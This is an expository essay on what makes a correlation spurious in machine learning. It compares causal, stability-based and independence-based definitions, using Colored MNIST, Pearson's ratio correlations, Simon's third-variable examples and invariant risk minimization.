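# What makes a correlation spurious: definitions by causal structure, stability and independence

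## What does a definition of spurious correlation have to do?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data that a model should not rely on. The term comes from statistics. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that statisticians use it for a correlation with no causal connection behind it, which arises by chance or through a third variable. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. They train a model on examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a photograph, a sentence or an X-ray) with a label, Y, that the model has to predict. A feature is any measurable property of the input, such as a word, a colour or the background of a picture. Training pushes the model to use whatever features go with the label in the examples, including some that its designers never wanted it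 to use.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual illustration, a hypothetical neural network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, which a person would easily recognize. In this example, the animal's shape is the core feature, the one the designer wants the model to use, and the background is the spurious feature.

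The camels are a thought experiment, but in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed real photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Their main experiment used camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife from a fixed spot, so the background hardly changes. Their classifier got 19% of the animals wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41% at new locations in the same region.

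The weakness of those 2018 models has not gone away with scale. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 later systems that answer questions about images. It used 124 multiple-choice questions in which something in the picture points to the wrong answer, such as ski poles in the hands of a person who is only walking. No system scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, although the same systems answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. Part of this gap is due to selection, because the team started from questions that GPT-4o, one of the 15, had answered wrongly. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still starts from the premise that such models can rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

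### What the intuition leaves open

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, writes that spurious correlations are commonly understood as features that are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". He adds that researchers often use the term without defining it formally. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Two people can accept both descriptions and still disagree about whether a particular feature is spurious.

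"Unreliable in general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the range of conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that detecting grass instead of cows is a successful strategy if cows are on grassland in most of the data. A farmer who will only photograph cows on Irish pastures can rely on grass. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) compare Ireland with India, where many more pictures show cows on city streets. If the model has to work in India too, grass becomes unreliable, even though the training pictures are the same. Over a wide enough range of conditions, the animal's shape is also unreliable, because there are plush cows and people in cow costumes.

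"Useful" is also unclear, because a feature can help on its own, only in combination with others, or only as long as better features are missing. It is also unclear whether "spurious" describes the pattern in the data or the model's use of it. Every cow picture in the training data may contain grass, for example, without the model using the grass. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, separates the two by first looking for attributes that correlate with the label and then testing which of them a trained classifier exploits.

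### Tools from probability and causation

Two variables A and B are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other, as with clouds and rain. They are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) for all their values. In this subject, correlation means any dependence, linear or not.

Independence can be marginal or conditional. A feature is marginally independent of the label if the feature alone carries no information about the label. For example, a staircase lamp may have two switches, one on each floor, each up half the time regardless of the other. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both positions determines the answer. A feature is conditionally independent of the label if it carries no further information about the label once you know certain other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*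 (2018) uses a gas grill as an example of a causal system. The position of the grill's gas knob predicts how well done the meat will be, but a cook who can see the flame learns nothing more from the knob.

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Part of the graph for the grill is knob → gas level → flame → cooked meat. A direct cause is called a parent of its effect, so gas level is a parent of flame. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone pours kerosene on the grill and lights it, the flame is high wherever the knob is set, and the meat cooks without the knob turning. Observing a high flame gives evidence about the knob's position, but making the flame high doesn't change that position, and this difference between observing and intervening separates causation from correlation.

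Besides chance, correlations between variables with no causal link have two common sources, confounders and selection. A confounder is a common cause of both variables. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tide and moonlight correlate. Selection occurs when an example's inclusion in the data depends on both variables. If a picture agency accepts only typical-looking photographs, its archive will show cows on grass and camels on sand even if the animals wander everywhere.

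Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation between cows and grass to selection, whereas *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* treats it as mostly natural, since grazing cows do stand on grass. Often we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Suppose X and Z are dependent but become independent once Y is known. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all fit that pattern, so we can't distinguish them from the independences alone, however large the sample.

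The last concept is the environment, a set of conditions under which data are collected, with its own probability distribution. For example, photographs from Ireland and photographs from India form two environments. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the idea formally. Its environments can come from designed experiments or from changes that nobody controls or can describe precisely, as long as the way the target variable responds to its direct causes stays the same.

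### A running example: shape and colour

Photographs of cows are too messy for exact calculation, so the competing definitions need a smaller test case. Arjovsky and colleagues supplied one, Colored MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey, and their recipe turns each digit into a coloured image with a yes-or-no label:

1. Record the shape as 1 if the digit is 5 to 9, and as 0 if it is 0 to 4.
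2. Copy the shape value into the label, then flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Copy the final label into the colour value, then flip that with a probability that depends on the environment: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other, 90% in the test environment.
4. Paint the digit red if the colour value is 1 and green if it is 0.

The causal graph is therefore shape → label → colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Predicting the label from the colour is anticausal, meaning that it infers a cause from its effect, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms.

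If the two shape groups are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probabilities. For a red digit of shape 1 in the 90% environment, label 1 has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and label 0 has a weight of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The label is therefore 1 with probability 0.675 / 0.700, or 96.4%. The table gives the probability that the label is 1 for each set of image features a model might use.

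| What the model knows | Training, colour agrees 90% | Training, colour agrees 80% | Test, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape 1 and red | 96.4% | 92.3% | 25.0% |
| Shape 1 and green | 25.0% | 42.9% | 96.4% |
| Shape 0 and red | 75.0% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| Shape 0 and green | 3.6% | 7.7% | 75.0% |

In the rows where the two features disagree, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments. For example, a green digit of shape 1 is more likely to have label 0. Over the two training environments together, a rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time, and a rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. In the test environment, the colour rule is right 10% of the time and the shape rule is still right 75% of the time. Networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored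 well below chance there.

Arjovsky and colleagues assign the colour from the final label, after the random flip, so the colour carries information about the flip that the shape does not. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes the construction in the same order. If they had assigned the colour from the shape instead, the graph would be label ← shape → colour, with shape as a confounder, and the colour would not help predict the label once the shape was known. In the actual construction, it helps a great deal. Shape and colour are still independent given the label. In the 90% environment, for example, 90% of the digits with label 1 are red, whatever their shape.

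The label responds to interventions on shape but not on colour. Repainting a finished image leaves its label unchanged, so among randomly repainted images the label is 1 half the time, whatever the new colour. Setting the shape to 1 before the label is generated makes the label 1 with probability 75%.

Kamath and colleagues study an abstract version of the same problem with two binary features, but they draw the label first and then derive both shape and colour from it, which gives the graph shape ← label → colour. With the same agreement rates, every number in the table stays the same. But intervening on the shape no longer changes the label, and neither does repainting. Someone with only the images and labels could not tell which of the two recipes produced them.

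### Three demands and five candidates

Philosophers often replace a vague concept with an exact one, which Rudolf Carnap called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one and fruitful, with simplicity ranked after these. He allowed it to depart from ordinary usage where that served a purpose, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. For spurious correlation, three more specific demands seem reasonable.

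A definition should match the clear cases. The background behind the cow and the colour of the digits should both count as spurious. Bell and Wang recall another case, in which a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed between hospitals and was unrelated to the patient's lungs. Other features, such as the shape of a cow, should clearly not count as spurious, and a definition that includes them fails to make the distinction people wanted the word for.

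It should also be possible to check the definition with data that someone can obtain. Most projects have one dataset. Some have data from several environments, or once did. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled it together, which destroyed the information about what was stable from one writer to the next. A team may be able to make new data, as Yang and colleagues did when they generated pairs of image sets with and without the suspect object. Eisenstein doubts that data can ever be enough, because he thinks no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the task. The two recipes for the coloured digits give his argument some support.

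Finally, a definition should help a designer decide how a model should treat a feature. A model that ignores the colour loses 10 percentage points of accuracy in training and gains 65 in the test environment, so whether it should do so depends on which environment it will face. The designer could also give the colour less weight or collect different data. This requirement is in tension with the need for a check, because a single dataset most easily shows associations within that dataset, while advice concerns data that nobody has collected yet.

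Carnap thought that several explications of one concept could exist side by side for different purposes, so the candidates below need not have a single winner. Researchers use at least five:

- A correlation is spurious if the feature predicts the label without causing it, which is close to the usage in *Probing the Probes* (2025), where a spurious feature is one that predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it.
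- A correlation is spurious if the relation between feature and label changes from one environment to another, the reading that Arjovsky and colleagues develop.
- A correlation is spurious if the feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label at all, the criterion that *UNMASK* adopts.
- A correlation is spurious if the feature carries no further information about the label once the core features are known.
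- A correlation is spurious if a change to the feature alone, with everything else as it was, should leave the model's output the same; Eisenstein applies a similar test to the label itself, and calls feature and label counterfactually invariant when intervening on the feature does not change the label of any given example.

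## Does spurious simply mean not causal?

Under the oldest of the five definitions, a correlation is spurious if the feature predicts the label without causing it. But the statisticians who first wrote about spurious correlations were addressing narrower problems, and the causal definition took most of a century to reach its current form.

### Ratios, mixtures and a fluke

Karl Pearson, whom the usual correlation coefficient is named after, wrote about "spurious correlation" in an 1897 paper on the measurement of organs. Biologists of the time often worked with ratios, which they called indices, such as skull breadth divided by skull length. Pearson pointed out that two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even if someone picks the underlying measurements at random.

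For example, if three independent coin tosses set x (2 or 4), y (2 or 4) and z (1 or 2), then x and y are uncorrelated. But x/z and y/z both average 3 when z is 1 and 1.5 when z is 2, so the two ratios have a correlation of 0.47.

*An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook by the statistician George Udny Yule, derives an approximate formula for the correlation between two ratios that share a denominator, when the numerators and denominator are uncorrelated. The correlation is about v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)), where v₁ and v₂ are the relative spreads (standard deviation divided by mean) of the two numerators and v₃ is that of the denominator. If all three spreads are equal, the correlation is 0.5. An exercise in the book gives Pearson's relative spreads for a set of skulls as 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. With these numbers, the breadth/length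 and height/length ratios would have a correlation of about 0.43 even if every breadth, height and length came from a different skull.

Pearson imagined an imp who mixes up the measurements in this way. Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, did the same with real data. In 1,149 men, head length and the breadth/length index had a correlation of −0.43. When he paired the lengths with breadths from other men's heads, the correlation was −0.70. Frets subtracted one correlation from the other and inferred a small positive link between length and breadth, although subtracting correlation coefficients in this way is not strictly valid.

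This early usage does not fit "not causal" very well. A longer head of the same breadth has a lower index, so changing the length does change the index, if only by definition. Pearson objected to a correlation "solely due to his arithmetic" (quoted in Brett, 2004), with no biology behind it. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quotes Pearson as saying that a mixture of different groups can show a correlation absent within every group, and that this too "may properly be called spurious".

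Mixtures are common in machine learning, and the metal token in the chest X-rays is one example. Suppose one hospital puts the token on the left and finds pneumonia in 30% of its patients, while another puts it on the right and finds pneumonia in 10%. Within each hospital, the token carries no information about pneumonia, but in the pooled data, pneumonia is three times as likely when the token is on the left.

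In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.9512. Yule considered and rejected the idea that the progress of science was a common cause of both declines. He also refused to count time itself as a cause. He thought the correlation was "simply a fluke" and that a much longer record would show no appreciable link.

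By the ordinary significance test, Yule's correlation was too large to attribute to chance. If 46 pairs of numbers come from unrelated variables, their correlation has a standard error of about 0.147, and Yule's figure was 6.45 times that. But the test assumes that the years are independent, whereas each year's marriage share was close to the previous year's. Yule showed how much this matters with two sine curves a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation over a whole period is exactly zero. Over a short stretch, each curve is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. The most frequent values are therefore the ones furthest from the true value of zero. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, later proved a version of his finding for two independent Wiener processes, which are random walks in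 continuous time.

### The third variable

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, explicitly made causation part of the definition. In *Spurious Correlation: A Causal Interpretation* (1954), he asked when a third variable shows that a correlation is spurious. In one of his examples, groups with more married members eat less candy. Married people are older on average, and older people eat less candy, so holding age constant nearly eliminates the correlation between marriage and candy.

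Suppose, using invented figures, that age has a correlation of 0.8 with marriage and −0.75 with candy, and that all the relations are linear. If age is the only thing that connects marriage to candy, their correlation should be 0.8 × (−0.75) = −0.6. If the observed correlation is also −0.6, age accounts for all of it.

Simon used a second example to show that the arithmetic isn't enough to identify a spurious correlation. Among women factory workers, groups with more married women had more absences, and this correlation also nearly vanished when the analyst held hours of housework constant. Simon did not call it spurious, because he thought that marriage led to more housework, which led to absences. The graph is marriage → housework → absences in the factory example, but marriage ← age → candy in the candy example. Both graphs predict that the correlation will vanish when the middle variable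 is held constant, so Simon needed assumptions about the direction of causation to tell them apart, such as that eating less candy doesn't make people older.

In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned the search for a third variable into a general principle. As Moneda presents it in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (2021), if X and Y are dependent, some variable Z causes both, and X and Y are independent once Z is known. Z may be X or Y itself, which covers the case where one causes the other. On this view, a correlation is spurious if Z has to be a third variable. In Moneda's example, ice cream and crime both increase on hot days, so Z is the temperature.

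Often nobody has measured Z. Pearl's definition of spurious association can establish that a hidden common cause exists without any measurement of it. *Pearls of Causality #9* (2021) sets out the definition in terms of contexts, where a context fixes the values of some other observed variables, or of none. X and Y are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context and there are two further variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and two contexts, S₁ and S₂, such that:

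- in context S₁, Z₁ is dependent on X but independent of Y;
- in context S₂, Z₂ is dependent on Y but independent of X.

For example, the height of the tide (X) and the brightness of the night (Y) correlate because the moon drives both. Let Z₁ be an onshore wind, which pushes the water up, and Z₂ be cloud, which darkens the night. Assume that wind and cloud are unrelated, and leave both contexts empty. If high water made the night brighter, windy nights would be brighter. They aren't, which rules out an arrow from tide to brightness. If a bright night raised the water, cloud would lower it. It doesn't, which rules out the opposite arrow. The only explanation left is a common cause, which we can infer without knowing about the moon.

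If X is known to come before Y, then Y cannot cause X, and the test needs only Z₁. Without suitable extra variables, the test is inconclusive. This is a serious limitation in machine learning, where a dataset may contain only images and labels. The test also assumes that no two effects cancel exactly.

### Chance, common causes and selection

Neither Reichenbach's principle nor Pearl's test handles selection well. Suppose the picture agency that prefers typical photographs accepts all of those but only one in five of the others. Then 83% of the cow pictures in its archive show grass, even if cows stand on grass and sand equally often. Moneda notes that Reichenbach's principle leaves out such cases. Pearl's test can miss them too, because within the archive anything that affects which animal appears in a picture also becomes informative about the background, so there may be no variable that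 can serve as Z₁.

Correlations due to selection or a common cause exist in the distribution that produces the data, whereas a chance correlation exists only in the sample. Bell and Wang give the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air pollution, which disappears in a new sample, but their link between tides and moonlight would persist. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore removes chance correlations but only gives a more precise estimate of those due to selection or a common cause.

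One reason to use a single word for all of them is that a learning algorithm has only the sample to learn from, and with enough features some will correlate with the label by chance. Among 10,000 features unrelated to the label, about four would correlate with it beyond ±0.5 in a random sample of 46 cases. Moneda similarly notes that in large tables of data, some features correlate with the target even after someone shuffles the target.

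But researchers already call it overfitting when a model learns chance patterns in its training examples, and they can detect it with fresh examples from the same source. A model that relies on the grass in the archive would pass that check, so it seems better to keep chance correlations separate. Yule's time series are hard to classify this way, because his chance correlation would disappear with more data, but only if the record were far longer than anyone had.

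### Which causal links count?

Even leaving chance correlations aside, "not causal" can mean several things. On a strict reading, only the parents of the label are legitimate features. On a looser reading, any ancestor counts, meaning any variable from which a chain of arrows leads to the label. On the loosest reading, the chain can run in either direction, so effects of the label count too.

*Ship of State* (Futility Closet, 2010) reprints a story of Simon's that distinguishes direct causes (parents in a causal graph) from indirect ones (more distant ancestors). A statistician finds that English counties with more old maids have larger clover crops. Old maids keep cats, cats eat field mice, field mice are enemies of bumblebees, and bumblebees fertilize clover. On the strict reading, only the bumblebees count as a cause, so the correlation between old maids and clover is spurious. Yet if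 the story is true, fewer old maids would mean less clover. The strict reading also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the graph omits cats, mice and bees, the number of old maids becomes a parent of the clover crop, and the correlation is no longer spurious.

Symptoms are a harder case. Influenza causes fever, but fever doesn't cause influenza, and a pill that lowers the fever doesn't affect the infection. The correlation between fever and influenza is therefore spurious on the two stricter readings. But doctors routinely rely on symptoms, and few people would object. Arjovsky and colleagues take the strict side in a worked example with the graph X₁ → Y → X₂. They describe the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone as the causal explanation, and they call the correlations in the regressions that use X₂ spurious, although their stated reason is that those correlations vary.

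Under the loosest reading, the fever no longer counts as spurious, but this reading is too loose. The colour in the coloured digits no longer counts as spurious either, because the label causes it.

| Feature and label | Only parents count | Any ancestor counts | Either direction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebees, to predict clover | Not spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| Old maids, to predict clover | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
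| Fever, to predict influenza | Spurious | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Colour, to predict a digit's label | Spurious | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Moonlight, to predict the tide | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |

The rows for fever and colour are identical because both features have the same graph, label → feature. A definition based only on the arrows between a feature and its label therefore cannot classify colour as spurious without also classifying fever as spurious. I think this is the main problem with the causal definition.

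 Anyone who wants both verdicts has to bring in something else, such as how stable each mechanism is or what the model is for.

### Do images cause their labels?

To apply any of these readings to photographs, we have to know whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Under this distinction, recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's choice of digit causes the strokes on the paper.

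The direction of causation matters, for example, when a team has many images but few labels. If the label causes the image, unlabelled images can help, because images of sevens tend to resemble each other and form a cluster. If the image causes the label, and the process that produces images is unrelated to the process that labels them, unlabelled images carry no information about the labelling rule.

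Arjovsky and colleagues defend the opposite view of image labelling in a dialogue between two graduate students at the end of their paper. They argue that the labels in a training set come from people who looked at the pixels and wrote down what they saw, so the causal arrow runs from pixels to label and learning to predict the labels is a causal problem. The anticausal problem, in their account, is to work back from the pixels to the things in nature that produced them.

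The two sides are largely talking about different variables: the digit the writer meant and the digit an annotator reported. These usually agree, but a carelessly written 7 may be labelled as a 1. Similarly, if a radiologist labels an X-ray by reading it, the image causes the label, but if the label comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes both the test result and the shadow on the image. The two ways of generating the coloured digits differ in a similar way.

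On the annotators' view, grass can be a direct cause of the label "cow". When the animal is blurred or far away, an annotator may guess "cow" because of the grass. The grass is then not spurious under the strict reading, although most designers would still want the model to ignore the grass.

### Tides and moonlight

The main objection to the causal definition is that some correlations are dependable even though neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Changing the tide would not change the moonlight, so their correlation is "technically spurious". But it reflects a stable natural phenomenon, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well. If calling a feature "spurious" is supposed to mean that a model should not rely on it, the causal definition is wrong in this case.

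Defenders of the definition can reply that non-causal correlations are more likely to break. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives a general reason for this, called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. A causal graph splits the joint distribution into separate mechanisms, one for each variable given its parents. According to the hypothesis, a small change in conditions usually alters only a few of these mechanisms. If so, a prediction that depends on a single mechanism is less likely to break than one that depends on several.

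Suppose that every mechanism has a 10% chance of changing in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that the basis of a prediction changes depends on the graph:

- If the feature is the label's only parent, the prediction depends on one mechanism, the one that produces the label. The risk is 10%.
- If the feature is an effect of the label, as with fever, the prediction depends on how common the disease is and on how often it causes fever. The risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.
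- If the two share a cause, as with tides and moonlight, the prediction depends on the behaviour of the cause and on both of its effects. The risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of people without it do. In a clinic where 10% of the patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of having influenza. Outside the influenza season, when only 1% of patients have it, that chance drops to about 8%, although the disease causes fever as often as before. This kind of change would not affect a rule based on the label's parents. Peters and colleagues made this connection between parents and stability exact in a theorem.

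The reply's weak point is its assumption that all mechanisms are equally likely to change. The moon's orbit is about as steady as anything we can observe, so three mechanisms that depend on it may be safer than one that depends on human habits. Clouds and street lamps can make moonlight a less reliable predictor, but the tide will keep following the moon. Causal mechanisms can also change, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic that used to cure the infection. Moneda collected news articles about Brazilian football clubs and found that a player's name could identify the club until the player transferred. He suspects that even causal relations in social life are far less constant than physical laws. Counting arrows gives a rough guess about which correlations will break, and a better guess requires knowing or measuring how the mechanisms behave under different conditions.

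## Is a correlation spurious when it changes between environments?

A researcher can collect data under different conditions and check which relationships stay the same, instead of guessing which mechanisms will change. Under the stability definition, a set of features is acceptable if the average label given those features, written E[Y | features], is the same in every environment. If it differs, the correlation is spurious. For the coloured digits, the label is 0 or 1, so E[Y | features] is the probability that the label is 1. This probability is the same in all three environments for a digit of shape 1 but varies for a red digit, so shape is acceptable and the correlation between colour and the label is spurious.

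This definition doesn't need a causal graph, so the same correlations count as spurious under both ways of generating the coloured digits, whether the shape causes the label or the label causes the shape.

### Invariant causal prediction

The stability test started as a method for discovering causes. Peters and colleagues call their version invariant causal prediction (ICP). It relies on the fact that a variable responds to its parents in the same way whatever happens elsewhere in the graph, as long as nobody intervenes on the variable itself. The label's full set of parents therefore always passes the test. Other sets may pass too, so ICP doesn't treat passing as proof of causation. It works in three steps:

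1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the label's distribution given those features is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining subset.

The set of parents should be among the remaining subsets, so a feature that belongs to all of them has to be a parent. If each test has a 5% error rate, the probability that ICP reports no false causes is at least 95%.

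The drawback of this guarantee is that the method often reports nothing. In the two training environments of the coloured digits, shape passes, but so does the empty set, because half the labels are 1 in both environments. No feature belongs to the empty set, so ICP reports no causes. Suppose the researcher adds a third environment in which 80% of the digits have shape 1, and that shape does cause the label. Then 65% of the labels there are 1, the empty set fails, and ICP can report shape.

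### One cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the stability definition with three numerical variables and the graph X₁ → Y → X₂:

- X₁ is random, with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus independent noise of variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus independent noise of variance 1.

The task is to predict Y with a linear rule, using two training environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best coefficient for a single feature is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. For X₂ this is 2σ² / (2σ² + 1), which depends on the environment. For X₁ it is σ² / σ², which is always 1.

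| Features used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the first row has stable coefficients, so X₁ is acceptable and X₂ is spurious. But the difference between 0.952 and 0.976 is small, and the X₂ rule has less than a tenth of the X₁ rule's error in both environments, so someone who saw only these data might well prefer X₂.

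The preference would be a mistake if the next environment had σ² = 0.1. A rule fitted to the pooled training data would multiply X₂ by about 0.968. Its mean squared error in the new environment would be 0.94, compared with 0.1 for the X₁ rule. If someone intervened on X₂ and set it to a million, as Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, the X₂ rule would be wrong by nearly a million.

ICP would reject X₁ in this example because it requires the whole distribution of Y given X₁ to stay the same, and the spread of Y around X₁ doubles from one environment to the other. Arjovsky and colleagues require only the average of Y given X₁ to stay the same, because varying amounts of noise are common in practice and don't change the best prediction.

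*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) includes a variant in which each of the three variables has its own noise level. Suppose the noise in Y and in X₂ has variance 1, and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 10 to 20. When X₂ is the only feature, its coefficient rises from 0.917 to 0.955, so X₂ alone is still unstable. But the best rule that uses both features is 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ in both environments, so the pair passes the test. Whether a model may use X₂ therefore depends on which mechanism differs between the environments and on which other features the model has.

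### Invariant risk minimization

ICP chooses from a list of meaningful variables, but a photograph provides only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn stable features from such data. They split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a rule w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, IRM looks for

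the Φ and w that minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w has to be the best possible rule for Φ in every training environment separately.

Without the condition on w, this would be ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). The condition excludes colour, because the best prediction for a red digit is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. For the usual measures of error, one rule can be the best in every environment exactly when E[Y | Φ] is the same across environments for each feature value that occurs in more than one of them.

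The exact problem is hard to solve because each candidate Φ requires a search over rules in every environment. A practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies the model's outputs by a number, set to 1, and calculates how quickly the error in each environment would change if that number changed. The penalty is the square of this slope times a weight λ. In the numerical example, the pooled rule 0.968 X₂ would have a lower error in the first environment if its predictions were 1.6% smaller, and in the second if they were 0.8% larger. Both slopes are therefore nonzero and the rule is penalized, while the rule 1 × X₁ is not.

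### When does stable mean causal?

The training environments are only a sample of the conditions that a model may face. Arjovsky and colleagues define the full set as every environment that a "valid" intervention can produce. An intervention is valid if it creates no loops in the graph, leaves the label's average given its parents unchanged and keeps the label's variance given its parents within finite bounds. Anything else may change, and they mention environments in which someone switches off the Sun.

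They then claim that three properties of a prediction rule are equivalent:

- The rule is invariant across all valid interventions.
- It has the lowest possible worst-case error across them.
- It predicts the label's average from its parents and uses nothing else.

The numerical example shows why this is plausible. A valid intervention can set X₂ to any value, so a rule that gives X₂ any weight can be wrong by any amount, and only the X₁ rule has a bounded error.

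The argument assumes that the label's average response to its parents never changes, that the parents are among the available features, and that the environments include drastic changes to everything else. If nobody can set X₂ to a million, a rule that uses X₂ may have the lower worst-case error. Whether moonlight is a stable predictor of the tides also depends on which environments are included. If the Sun went out, the moon would still raise tides but there would be no moonlight, so the correlation is not stable across all valid interventions. It may be stable across the nights that a harbour master will actually see.

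Arjovsky and colleagues did not prove the equivalence. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that a solution to the exact IRM problem has the lowest worst-case error under certain conditions. The worst case is taken over all environments in which the label's distribution given certain features stays the same. Those features need not be causes of the label. The most demanding condition is that any representation that is stable across the training environments is also stable in every other environment. Toyota and Fukumizu say that this isn't true in general, and they leave open which training environments would guarantee it in their setting. The training data must also cover all values of the stable features.

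### IRM on the coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRMv1 with ordinary training on the coloured digits. They also trained a network on grey versions of the images, so it could not use colour.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
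| Best possible rule using only shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost 16.6 percentage points of accuracy in training but gained 49.8 points in the test environment. Its test accuracy was still lower than that of the network given only grey images, which shows that it relied on colour a little.

However, the comparison makes IRM look better than it should. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRM partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which would not be available in a real project, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues tried 100 random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But when they chose among the trained IRM models using only the training environments, the one they picked did worse on the test than always predicting zero, which is halfway between the two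 labels.

### Which environments count?

With a single environment, no correlation can change, so none is spurious under the stability definition. In ICP, the empty set then passes the test along with the others, so the method identifies no causes and leaves every feature unclassified.

If a correlation is spurious whenever it changes between environments, then every correlation is spurious once every conceivable environment is included. For example, if the annotators in one environment swap the two labels, a digit's shape agrees with its label 25% of the time in that environment instead of 75%. Kamath and colleagues note that a single irrelevant environment is enough to destroy a stable relation. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases through their definition of a valid intervention, because prediction is impossible if the label's own mechanism can change arbitrarily.

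Between these extremes, whether a feature counts as spurious can depend on the choice of environments. For example, fever may be a stable sign of influenza within one season but not when the data include another. Even the shape of the digits is stable only relative to some environments. Suppose that the label causes the shape, as in the recipe of Kamath and colleagues, and that 90% of the labels in a new environment are 1. A digit of shape 1 then has label 1 with probability 96.4%, not 75%. If the shape causes the label, changing how common each shape is doesn't change this probability.

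The definition also counts a correlation as spurious whether it changes slightly or reverses completely. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one environment in which 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, and another in which both figures are 70%. The link between animal and background changes, so an invariant model has to ignore the background. Ignoring it is a good choice if the figures might fall to 0%, but the model loses useful information wherever they stay above 50%.

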